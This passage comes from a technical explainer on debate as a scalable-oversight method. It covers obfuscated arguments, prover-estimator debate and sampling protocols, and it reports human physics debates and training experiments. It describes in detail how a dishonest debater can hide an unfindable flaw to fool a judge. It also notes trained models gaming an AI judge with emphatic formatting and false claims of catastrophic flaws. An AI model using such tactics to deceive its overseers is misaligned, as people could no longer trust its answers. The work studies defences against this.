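The required accuracy is high. In the version with fixed judgments, suppose an honest Alice predicts each verdict correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that she gets all 2,000 right is

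$$0.999^{2{,}000}\approx 0.135.$$

In the other 86% of debates, her transcript contains at least one mistake, and an opponent who finds it wins, even if the mistake doesn't affect her conclusion. The honest debater therefore still has to get every step right, even though the judge doesn't have to check them all.

The version with varying judgments allows errors, but only very small ones in the published proof. With $K=1$, an honest Alice's probabilities must be within 1/1,200 of the truth, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. She gets this accuracy by sampling from her own simulation of people, about 80 million times per question if the review has a million steps. A language model might be able to state the probability directly instead. More sampling cannot correct a simulation that differs from real people. If Alice says 75% and the true share is 76%, a dishonest Bob can stop the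 debate there and will almost certainly win.

The looser tolerance of five points would allow for that error. But if Alice's prediction were wrong by four points, only one point would be left for sampling error, and the judge would need about 23,000 answers instead of 920. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overstate AI systems' ability to simulate people, and they leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

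The debaters must also be able to write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time and care. The caffeine review meets this requirement because the researcher's plan already divides the work into steps that people understand. Other tasks may not divide easily. A model that has read millions of documents may recognise a mistranslated sentence at once, while an argument that people could check might have to go through thousands of examples of how speakers use a phrase. The theorem's bound of $T\log T$ is stated in terms of the length of that argument, and the model's own method may be far shorter. If the model needs 10,000 steps but the argument that people can check needs the square of that, an honest Alice has to write out 100 million steps to defend her answer.

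She could avoid most of this work by writing only an outline and expanding whichever part Bob disputes. But Bob found mistakes in the full transcript by carrying out the same steps and comparing results, whereas with an outline he has to know which part is false before anybody has worked through the details.

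## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

A debater who sees only the outline of an argument can be certain it contains a mistake without knowing where. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they held debates between people to find rules that reliably favour the truth.

### Physics debates between people

In the debates described in *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, two people who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating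 ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same. The team tried to avoid questions whose answers people know only from observation. For example, videos show the answer to one question about slinkies, but none of the debaters could find a good explanation for it.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team therefore introduced rounds. Each debater makes a few short claims and objects to some of the opponent's, and the next round deals with a single disputed claim. The judge decides the debate on the last and narrowest dispute. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had a list of tricks and of rules to counter them:

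| What the dishonest debater does | Rule that counters it |
|---|---|
| Steers the debate away from weak points | Each round covers one disputed claim |
| Makes true claims that mislead when taken together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changes what a term means | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from an earlier round |
| Raises the same question again and again | Choosing the next claim costs a debater part of the score |
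| Overstates how likely a claim is | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The last rule is necessary because if a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98 times out of 100. The team also screened its judges, since many of the online workers it first hired paid little attention. It accepted people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

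One trick still worked under all these rules. A dishonest debater could make a wrong argument whose flaw the opponent could not find, and the rules would count it as correct. This problem had already appeared in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes argued both sides. For the honest side, she argued that without friction the distances must be equal, or somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure that the second argument was wrong, but she could not find the wrong step.

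Barnes and Christiano later found that they could apparently construct such arguments, which they call obfuscated arguments, for every physics question they were studying. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but only a few of the many steps are wrong, and neither knows which.

### Denying every factor

Factoring gives the simplest example. Some tests quickly show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 91 were prime, dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation does not reveal that it is $7\times 13$. A refinement called the Miller–Rabin test works almost instantly on numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to factor the product of two large random primes, and RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

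*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit the difference. Suppose Alice claims that such a number, $N$, is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt N$ into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks an interval to dispute. Alice divides it into smaller intervals and makes the same claim about them. They continue until only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it divides $N$.

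Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that one of Alice's denials is false. For 91, Bob would dispute the interval from 6 to 9, because he can find the factor 7. But suppose $N$ has 617 digits, like RSA-2048, which Barnes and Christiano use in their version of the example. If Alice halves the range each time, Bob has to make about a thousand choices, and his chance of guessing them all correctly is less than one in $10^{300}$. If he could reliably choose the false half, he could factor $N$.

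Most of the proof for unlimited debaters still holds here. Because $N$ is composite, at least one of Alice's original denials is false. Whenever Bob picks an interval that contains a factor, at least one of her next denials is false too, and the judge can do the final division correctly. The proof fails because it assumes Bob can tell which denial is false. An unlimited Bob could try every possible factor, but if Bob can do only a feasible amount of work, he knows only that a false denial exists. If he disputes a true one, Alice passes the judge's check and wins.

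### A recipe for other false claims

Factoring is an unusual problem, but Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that can support any false claim $F$. Alice picks a statement $A$ that both debaters consider as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A\Rightarrow F.$$

The second claim is false only if $A$ is true and $F$ is false. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of Alice's claims is false: the second if $A$ is true, and the first if it isn't. Bob has to guess. If he disputes $A$, Alice picks another uncertain statement, $B$, and supports $A$ with

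$$B\Rightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A.$$

If $A$ is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on $B$. Alice can defend $A\Rightarrow F$ in the same way. After twenty rounds, the full argument would have about a million final claims, only one of them false. If Bob has to guess, he reaches the false one about once in a million debates.

Such an argument can look absurd in plain language. If $A$ is "the coin in this sealed box shows heads", Alice is claiming that the coin shows heads and that, if it does, the water level rises. In the physics debates, the dishonest debater therefore needs a subclaim that an honest debater might also make. The subclaim should be likely to be true if the dishonest answer is right, have about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong, and be substantial enough to support the answer. After many such steps,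 the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to derive the false answer easily.

### What happens to the savings from an outline

The same problem appears in the model behind doubly-efficient debate if the debaters know more than people do. Let the oracle $H$ stand for human judgment, as before, and let a second oracle, $D$, stand for what the debaters have learned. Each oracle returns yes, no or $\bot$, which means "don't know". $D$ can answer every question that $H$ can, and some that $H$ can't.

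The model in the earlier example now needs 10,000 steps when it consults $D$, while an argument that people can check needs 100 million. If Alice outlines her own steps and expands only the one that Bob disputes, she should need about 20,000 steps in all. This works as long as $D$ can give the correct answers, because Bob can then compare them with Alice's.

A dishonest Alice can instead fill her outline with questions $z$ for which $D(z)=\bot$ and answer all but one correctly. $D$ can't help Bob find the false answer, so he can either check one answer at random, with a one in 10,000 chance of picking the false one, or check every answer in detail, which again takes about 100 million steps.

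### Why simple repairs fall short

The judge could rule against any argument that Bob says contains a flaw he can't locate. That would defeat Alice's claim about $N$, but it would also let a dishonest Bob defeat long honest arguments by saying the same of them. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is unlikely to contain a flaw and the other says probably does. Checking a step would rarely help her tell the two cases apart, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so are almost all the steps in the dishonest one.

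The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote for comparison were long too. One already had around 30 claims when they had expanded less than half of it, and in its final claims the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about 100% against 96%. Suppose an argument needs all of its 60 steps to be correct, and a dishonest Bob gives each a 96% chance, independently of the others. He is then giving the whole argument a chance of only

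$$0.96^{60}\approx 0.09.$$

To side with Alice, the judge would have to tell near certainty from 96% confidence on a point of physics she barely understands. Barnes and Christiano found that judges would often need to be at least 99% confident, and thought it was probably unreasonable to expect this.

Choosing steps at random is not much better. If Alice makes $q$ subclaims in each of $d$ rounds, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that Bob needs about $q^d$ debates on average to catch a single flaw. With ten subclaims and six rounds, that is a million debates. More errors improve Bob's chance only in proportion to their number. In the earlier example of counting the primes below 1,024, Bob had one chance in 1,024 of guessing the error when the total was too high by one. If the total were too high by eight, with the errors spread over eight numbers, his chance would be one in 128.

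The judge also cannot reject arguments just because they are long or differ from the way the debater reached the conclusion. Honest experts often rely on intuitions and shortcuts, which they have to replace with long explanations when they argue before a layperson.

Bob could instead try to show that Alice's whole approach is suspect. In the factoring example, he can explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the Miller–Rabin test, so failing to find a flaw is weak evidence that Alice's argument has none but stronger evidence that the proof has none. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't think the factoring example would defeat debate. In physics, however, an expert may distrust an approach only because similar ones turned out messy in many earlier problems, and a judge who hasn't solved those problems can't check this.

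Another possible repair lets Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. He picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If she wrongly says no, he reveals the factor. But if she says "I don't know", the judge needs some reason to believe that this question was as hard as the ones in the debate. Bob's question also has to look exactly like a real one, or Alice could recognise the test and change her behaviour.

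For some problems, Bob cannot even make a question whose answer he knows. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string of bits that nobody can predict without computing it. Suppose Alice's argument depends on whether a given opening can be continued into a text whose hash is all zeros. To plant a question of this kind with a known answer, Bob would have to find a text that hashes to all zeros, which is itself infeasible. If the target could be any string instead of all zeros, he could choose the text first and use its hash as the target.

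### The limits for debate and amplification

The earlier theorems suggested that debate could let people check exponentially large arguments, as long as they could understand each step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this was too optimistic. They argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. As in NP, the judge checks a proof of polynomial length, but in MA the judge may also toss coins while checking it. If the debaters write out the whole proof, as in doubly-efficient debate, they no longer have trouble finding flaws, but debate can't go beyond MA.

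They say that in practice people can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer but unable to produce, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

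The problem also affects amplification, where a person might split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. For example, she could ask whether $N$ has a factor in each of a huge number of small intervals. A model trained on such questions could be right almost every time by always answering no, and the combined answer would then be that $N$ is prime. According to Barnes, people can't always distinguish a tree of subquestions like this from a good one without unpacking all of it, and amplification has no opponent to warn them that something is wrong.

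### How common the problem might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the 2020 experiments as a sign that competing debaters are likely to come to use obfuscated arguments in some settings. Nobody had set out to produce such arguments, and the method for constructing them does not depend on the details of physics. Mathematicians have also accepted incorrect proofs for years before anybody found the mistake, so a flaw can stay hidden even when many capable people want to find it.

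However, the human evidence is thin. Barnes acknowledged that the team had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. One reader noticed that in one example the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, as if they knew only that its conclusion was false. A better physicist might have found the mistake. Barnes has since said it is plausible that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters could have strengthened their arguments with more independent lines of evidence.

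Factoring may also be a misleading example, because a search for a factor reveals almost nothing until it succeeds. When the task is to find the best design or plan, more work usually finds a somewhat better answer. Bob could then refute Alice by using more computing time than she did.

Recent training experiments provide little evidence about how often obfuscated arguments arise. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained language models to debate solutions to competition mathematics problems before a judge that was also a language model. The main failure they describe is much cruder than obfuscation, with Bob using bold type and capital letters and insisting that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Alice also had little opportunity to hide an error in a part of the argument that nobody would expand, because she wrote out her solution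 and the judge saw the whole debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, which is designed to counter obfuscation by asking Bob for probabilities instead of the location of a flaw. However, they studied whether its incentives work in practice, not how often such arguments arise.

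## Debates limited to arguments that tolerate small errors

A debater who knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake can still estimate how likely each part is to contain it. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, requires only such estimates from Bob, the estimator. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, Bob assigns them probabilities, and Alice tries to show that his probabilities are wrong. In earlier recursive debates, Bob picked the subclaim to dispute and lost if he picked a true one. Here Alice picks it, and on average she gains nothing unless she knows something that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

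### The rules and the rewards

Alice and Bob start with an agreed rule for combining subclaims. For example, the claim that caffeine improves learning might count as true if most of 99 published studies are sound and support it. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol tosses a coin weighted by that probability and pays Alice a small reward if the result matches her answer.
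2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. The protocol draws one combination with those probabilities and applies the rule to see whether the claim comes out true. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability missed this result in the direction she named, and loses if it missed in the other direction.
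4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until she has made $d$ splits.
5. A person judges the last subclaim, using evidence from a fresh copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate and so can't tailor it. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and in which direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 30% and Alice says this is too low. If the drawn combination makes the claim true, she gains 0.7 units, and otherwise she loses 0.3. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims also imply 30%, she breaks even on average. If they imply 80%, she gains 0.5 units on average, because he has contradicted himself in the direction she predicted.

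The unit grows at each level by a factor of $\rho$, which measures how sensitive Alice's argument may be to errors. With $\rho = 4$ and five splits, the opening reward is 1/4,096. The unit is 1/1,024 at the first split, 1/256 at the second, and so on, up to 1/4 at the fifth. The person's verdict counts for 1.

### How Bob wins without finding the flaw

In the earlier example, Alice falsely claims that $N$, the product of two large primes, is prime. Bob knows that it isn't, so he gives her claim a probability of zero, and she misses the opening reward. She then divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Neither debater knows which of the ten claims is false.

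Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination he allows makes "$N$ is prime" false, which is consistent with his first answer. Each claim therefore has a 90% probability of being true. If a person could judge an interval immediately, Alice could pick one blindly and say that 90% was too low. She would then gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" would also average zero. If she splits the interval into ten smaller ones, Bob can give each a probability of 99%, and she is no better off.

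In this example Bob knows exactly what Alice doesn't know. The general proof can't assume that, so it builds his probabilities by repeated correction. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice could run a test that distinguishes his predictions from the true answers, on average over many questions, he adjusts his predictions to remove the difference. This method is called online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many adjustments he can need. After the last adjustment, none of the tests Alice can run is useful. Picking a subclaim and naming a direction is one of those tests, so it gains her almost nothing.

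Each adjustment uses only Alice's own methods, so Bob's computation stays within a bounded multiple of hers. But nobody can carry out the procedure in practice, because every adjustment depends on the true answers, and finding those may take exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training has to find him some other way.

Bob also has to know what Alice knows. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's post introducing the protocol, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. She could pick the false subclaim, say that 90% was too high, and collect 0.9 of a unit for exposing her own mistake. Irving replied that the theorem assumes the debaters have access to the same methods, as two copies of one model would, and that Bob might need to see Alice's thoughts or her context. If Alice is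 a stronger model, he expects her to find lines of argument that Bob can't defend against.

### Why an honest Alice comes out ahead

Since Alice earns about nothing by lying, she must reliably earn something by telling the truth, even if Bob is dishonest. Suppose 66 of the 99 studies support Alice's claim, but Bob gives the claim a probability of zero. To be consistent, he must say that fewer than 50 studies support it, so in every combination of results he considers possible, at least 17 of the 66 don't. The probabilities he gives for those 66 studies not supporting the claim must therefore average at least 17/66, or about 26%, so Alice can pick a study for which he is wrong by at least that much.

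If only 50 studies support the claim, Bob can defeat it with much smaller errors. He says that one of the 50 fails and that he doesn't know which. Each of his probabilities is then only two percentage points from the truth, but the claim comes out false every time.

The number $\rho$ measures this difference. Let $f$ be the rule that combines the subclaims, $z^*$ the true answers, and $z$ a combination drawn from Bob's probabilities. Alice's split is $\rho$-stable if, for every set of probabilities Bob could state,

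$$\Pr[f(z)\ne f(z^*)]\;\le\;\rho\,\max_i \Pr[z_i\ne z_i^*].$$

If no subclaim is off by more than one percentage point, the claim is off by at most $\rho$ points. With 66 studies, $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9, and with 50 studies it is 50.

With $\rho = 4$ and five splits, if Bob gives a true claim a probability of zero, he saves the 1/4,096 he would have paid at the start. To stay consistent, he must be wrong about some subclaim by at least 1/4 after the first split, 1/16 after the second, and 1/1,024 after the fifth. A person then judges that subclaim with the unit at 1, and Bob loses 1/1,024, four times what he saved. If he returns to the truth earlier, he contradicts himself while his error is larger and the unit smaller, and also loses 1/1,024. Bob therefore does best by being honest from the start.

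The theorem has two halves. If Alice can split every claim in a $\rho$-stable way and knows the answers to all the subclaims, she can secure an average reward of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any Bob, however powerful. And for any strategy of Alice's that gives the right answer to a share $c$ of the questions, some Bob of limited size holds her average reward below

$$\frac{c}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

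where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. This second half doesn't need stability. If Alice's argument is unstable she may lose although she is right, but she still can't profit from being wrong. In the words of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, they require stability "only for usefulness, not safety".

### The error in the first version

The June 2025 version instead defined stability in terms of small changes in the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the subclaims before it. Errors of that kind behave almost as if they were independent. If each of the 66 studies has at most a 5% chance of failing, whatever happened to the others, the chance that 17 or more fail is below one in ten million.

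But Bob may also say that the studies fail together, for example that there is a 19% chance that 17 of the 66, picked at random, are all wrong. Each study then still has only a 5% chance of failing overall, but the claim is false 19% of the time. The first definition did not account for linked failures, so the main theorem was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, who have since become co-authors, found and fixed the error. The corrected definition limits how far each subclaim's overall probability can be from the truth, and lets Bob link the failures in any way.

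The change makes stability harder to achieve. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one where 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies, for example, 95% confidence in the main claim, and the theorem required errors to halve at every level. Errors can shrink this way if the doubts about the subclaims are independent. If the subclaims might all be wrong together, 90% confidence in each supports no more than 90% confidence in the main claim. Under the corrected definition, $\rho$ is therefore at least 1 unless no combination of errors could change the outcome.

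### What the guarantee costs

With $\rho = 4$ and five splits, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only $1/4^6$, or 1/4,096, in a game where the last step alone can yield almost a full unit. This is a weak training signal, but it is far better than having Bob pick subclaims at random, since with 99 subclaims at each of five levels he would find a single flaw about once in 9.5 billion debates.

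The estimator is the more expensive part. Up to a constant factor, the proof bounds his size by

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question and each step may consult Alice. The repeated corrections account for $2^{2q}$, and the last factor of $2^q$ appears because Bob writes out a probability for every combination of answers. With four subclaims, $2^{3q}$ is 4,096. With ten it is about a billion, and with 99 it is about $10^{89}$. The 99 studies make a fairly stable argument, but one that no estimator of this kind could handle. Alice could work with smaller groups of studies, but that adds levels, and each level divides the guaranteed reward by $\rho$ again.

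The margin $\eta$ also has to be well below 1/4,096, or lying might be rewarded as much as telling the truth. Even with $\eta$ at exactly 1/4,096 and only four subclaims, the formula gives about $7\times10^{12}$ times $n$. This is an upper bound from a proof, and a trained model might do well with much less.

### Barnes's objection

In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She pointed out that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had given. They had asked how a judge could tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then ignore many honest ones too. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading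 because it refers to "avoiding" obfuscation.

Jacob Pfau, another commenter, wondered whether Barnes was unusual in having already seen this. He thought most people who knew about the problem would learn something from a proof that obfuscation threatens only the honest side's chance of winning. Irving agreed with Barnes and said AISI hoped to run more debates between people and build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments, because the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

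The objection seems right about the 2020 physics debates, where the honest arguments also depended on dozens of steps all being correct.

The new rules prevent a dishonest Alice from winning with an obfuscated argument, but they can also make an honest Alice lose if her argument is long and sensitive to small errors.

### Sampling a subclaim instead of estimating

The people who had found the error also published a simpler protocol, together with Brown-Cohen. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the choice of subclaim back to Bob but let him make it at random:

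1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. Under the agreed rule, her answers must imply the claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in her answers. If the result is above an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
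4. After $d$ splits, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support her claim and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance of finding a false answer. He doesn't have to judge any study himself or guess where Alice lied.

The calculation in step 2 extends this reasoning to any rule. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims would change the outcome. With 66 studies in favour, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, and makes the total as small as he can while every sensitive block still weighs at least 1:

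$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i\ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

The smallest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at Alice's answers. In the example, Bob gives each of the 66 studies a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero, for a total of 66/17. Finding the smallest total is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that well-known methods can solve. The program may have a condition for nearly every combination of subclaims, but for a simple rule such as a majority vote the answer is easy to write down.

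Every linear program has a twin with the same optimal value. Here the twin spreads weights $w_B$ over the sensitive blocks and makes their total as large as possible:

$$\max \sum_B w_B \quad\text{such that}\quad w_B\ge 0 \ \text{ and } \sum_{B\ni i} w_B\le 1 \ \text{ for every subclaim } i.$$

This version describes the best way to hide a lie by choosing which block to falsify so that no single subclaim is false too often. A dishonest estimator in prover-estimator debate faces the same calculation, so fractional block sensitivity equals the corrected $\rho$. The concept predates both protocols. According to *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016), two groups introduced it independently and showed that it equals, up to a constant factor, Aaronson's earlier measure of how many places a randomized checker must look at to verify a proof.

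The proof that Bob catches a lie is short. Suppose Alice's current claim is false. Her answers to the subclaims imply it, while the true answers imply the opposite, so the subclaims she got wrong form a sensitive block $B$. Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and his chance of landing in $B$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in B}t_i}{\sum_i t_i}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho},$$

because the block weighs at least 1 and the total is at most $\rho$. With probability at least $1/\rho$, then, the next claim under debate is false as well, and the same argument applies to it. After $d$ splits Alice is defending a false answer in front of a person with probability at least

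$$\rho^{-d}.$$

If she breaks a rule on the way, she loses sooner. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every time.

### Ninety-nine studies

Suppose that each study's soundness depends in turn on 99 pieces of evidence, and so on for five levels, which makes $99^5$ or about 9.5 billion final questions. How much Bob saves depends on how clear the majority is. The last column gives the number of runs needed to catch a false claim with 99% probability:

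| Alice's argument at each level | $\rho$ | Chance of a catch per run, at least | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority needed, 99 in favour | 1.98 | 1 in 30 | 138 |
| Majority needed, 66 in favour | 3.9 | 1 in 882 | 4,100 |
| Majority needed, 55 in favour | 9.2 | 1 in 65,000 | 300,000 |
| Majority needed, 50 in favour | 50 | 1 in 310 million | 1.4 billion |
| All 99 needed | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion | More than checking everything |

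Each run takes one human judgment, and Alice answers 99 subclaims at each of five levels. With 66 in favour, 4,100 runs need about two million answers from Alice and 4,100 judgments from people, instead of 9.5 billion judgments. Li and colleagues repeat the debate about $\rho^d\log n$ times to catch every false claim with a probability that approaches 1 as the questions get longer.

If an argument needs every subclaim to hold, $\rho$ equals the number of subclaims, because a single false one overturns it. The reverse claim, that some subclaim is false, is much easier to defend. For example, $\rho$ is 10,000 if Alice says that all 10,000 clauses of a contract are acceptable, but it is 1 if she says that the contract is unacceptable because of clause 814, since Bob then needs to look only at that clause.

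The figures also depend on people never misjudging a final question. If people get one in 1,000 wrong, Alice loses about four of her 4,100 runs when she is honest and about nine when she lies and hides it as well as possible. The judge can then no longer reject a claim the first time Alice loses and has to go by how often she loses, which takes more runs.

### Why no protocol does much better

Li and colleagues also prove that this cost is close to the minimum. They treat Bob and the judge as a single honest checker, show the checker the whole tree of subclaims, and count every question that either of them puts to human judgment. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and all the final questions are different, a checker who errs with probability at most $\delta$ needs at least

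$$(1-2\delta)\,\rho^{d}$$

questions. With 66 studies in favour at each of five levels and an error rate of 1%, that is 864.

To see why, suppose Alice falsifies 17 of the 66 supporting studies, chosen at random, and supports each false answer with evidence falsified in the same way. The probability that any particular final answer is false is then at most $(17/66)^5$, or one in 882. Until the checker asks about a false answer, it sees exactly what it would see if Alice were honest, so what it has learned doesn't help it choose the next question. After $m$ questions, the chance that the checker has asked about a false answer is at most $m/882$. This bound applies to every argument, not just to the hardest ones of a given size.

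The count doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, because it includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs only one human verdict, but Bob would have to predict the answers to all $q^d$ final questions.

The bound also assumes that human judgment is a black box, which the checker can learn about only by asking questions. If Bob knew that people who accept one trial from a series always accept the others, one answer would settle several questions, and the proof would no longer apply. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgment as Shamir's theorem requires, but some weaker assumption about it might lead to better protocols. They also suggest looking for ways Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since he can solve the same problems as she can.

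### Two kinds of guarantee

Both protocols work for the same class of stable arguments, but they promise different things:

| | Prover-estimator debate | Debate with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What a lie costs Alice | Up to $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in average reward | Defeat with probability at least $1/\rho^d$ |
| Where the guarantee holds | On average over many questions | On every question |
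| Bob's honest strategy | Depends on Alice's | The same against every Alice |
| Type of equilibrium | Stackelberg | Dominant strategies |

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's probabilities only have to match the truth on average over the questions that come up. On a particular question they may be badly wrong, and Alice's reward is then weak evidence of whether she was right. Accuracy on average is enough for training, where average rewards shape a model's behaviour, but it is less useful to somebody who wants to check one important answer. With sampling, a user can run the debate on that answer as often as necessary.

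In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The theorem for prover-estimator debate is that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium where she goes first. Bob's best response depends on what Alice does, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Guan and Hou trained a small language model in roughly this way, updating the estimator five times for each update to the prover. The two sides settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

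In the sampling protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. Bob follows the same instructions against every opponent, and they work even if Alice is more capable than he is and knows exactly where her flaw lies. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training. The signal from a single debate is still weak, because with $\rho = 4$ and five splits, a lying Alice may win 1,023 debates out of 1,024.

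### Which arguments are stable

Scientists already test some of their conclusions for stability. When they combine many studies, they often drop each study in turn and see whether the result changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar example from programming. If Alice uses many tests to support a large change to a program, Bob can doubt any one of them and still believe that the code works. If she puts everything into one giant function, he may suspect that it is full of bugs without being able to name one, and she has no stable argument that it works.

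Stability depends on the rule for combining subclaims as much as on the evidence, and the judge has to accept that rule. Replacing "every clause is acceptable" with "most clauses are acceptable" would lower $\rho$ from 10,000 to about 2, but a contract with one ruinous clause would then pass. Counting studies has the same weakness if they all rely on one faulty measurement. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask, without answering, whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

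Mathematical proof is the hard case because every step has to hold. A proof of 1,000 steps has a $\rho^d$ of 1,000 whether Alice presents it as ten parts of 100 steps or as three levels of ten. Barnes noted that the 2025 definition ruled out such arguments. The corrected definition allows them, but they take a lot of work unless they are short. To show that a 617-digit number is composite, Alice can set out the roughly 2,000 squarings of a primality test, and Bob would need about 2,000 runs on average to find a single false one. To claim falsely that the number is prime, she has to deny that any of about $10^{308}$ possible factors divides it, and any realistic limit on sensitivity rules that out.

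A proof checker such as Lean can verify a fully formal proof without any debate. Long arguments in ordinary language are harder to check because a person has to judge each step. In principle, Alice could rewrite a proof so that any error would spread to many places, as in the PCP theorem. Irving pointed out that this would produce as much independent evidence as anybody wanted, but the evidence would consist of questions about algebraic combinations of the original questions, and Alice has to be able to answer every subclaim she relies on.

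Pfau proposed testing how often stable arguments exist by asking whether a certain textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the steps doesn't show which proof the textbook uses, and the honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau did not know what would count as independent evidence of those qualities.

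## Models trained as provers and verifiers

Theorists designed every protocol described so far and proved what it guarantees. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether two neural networks could learn a protocol by playing against each other. In their game, the judge is a network called the verifier, which answers a yes-or-no question about an input after a more powerful network, the prover, sends it a single message. The verifier's reward depends on answering correctly, while the prover's depends only on getting a "yes", whether or not that is the right answer.

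In one example, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learns to check that spot. If there is no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of whatever looks most like one, and the verifier rejects it. The coordinates are a short proof of the kind that defines NP, and the networks learned to use them without being programmed to.

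### Why the verifier has to commit first

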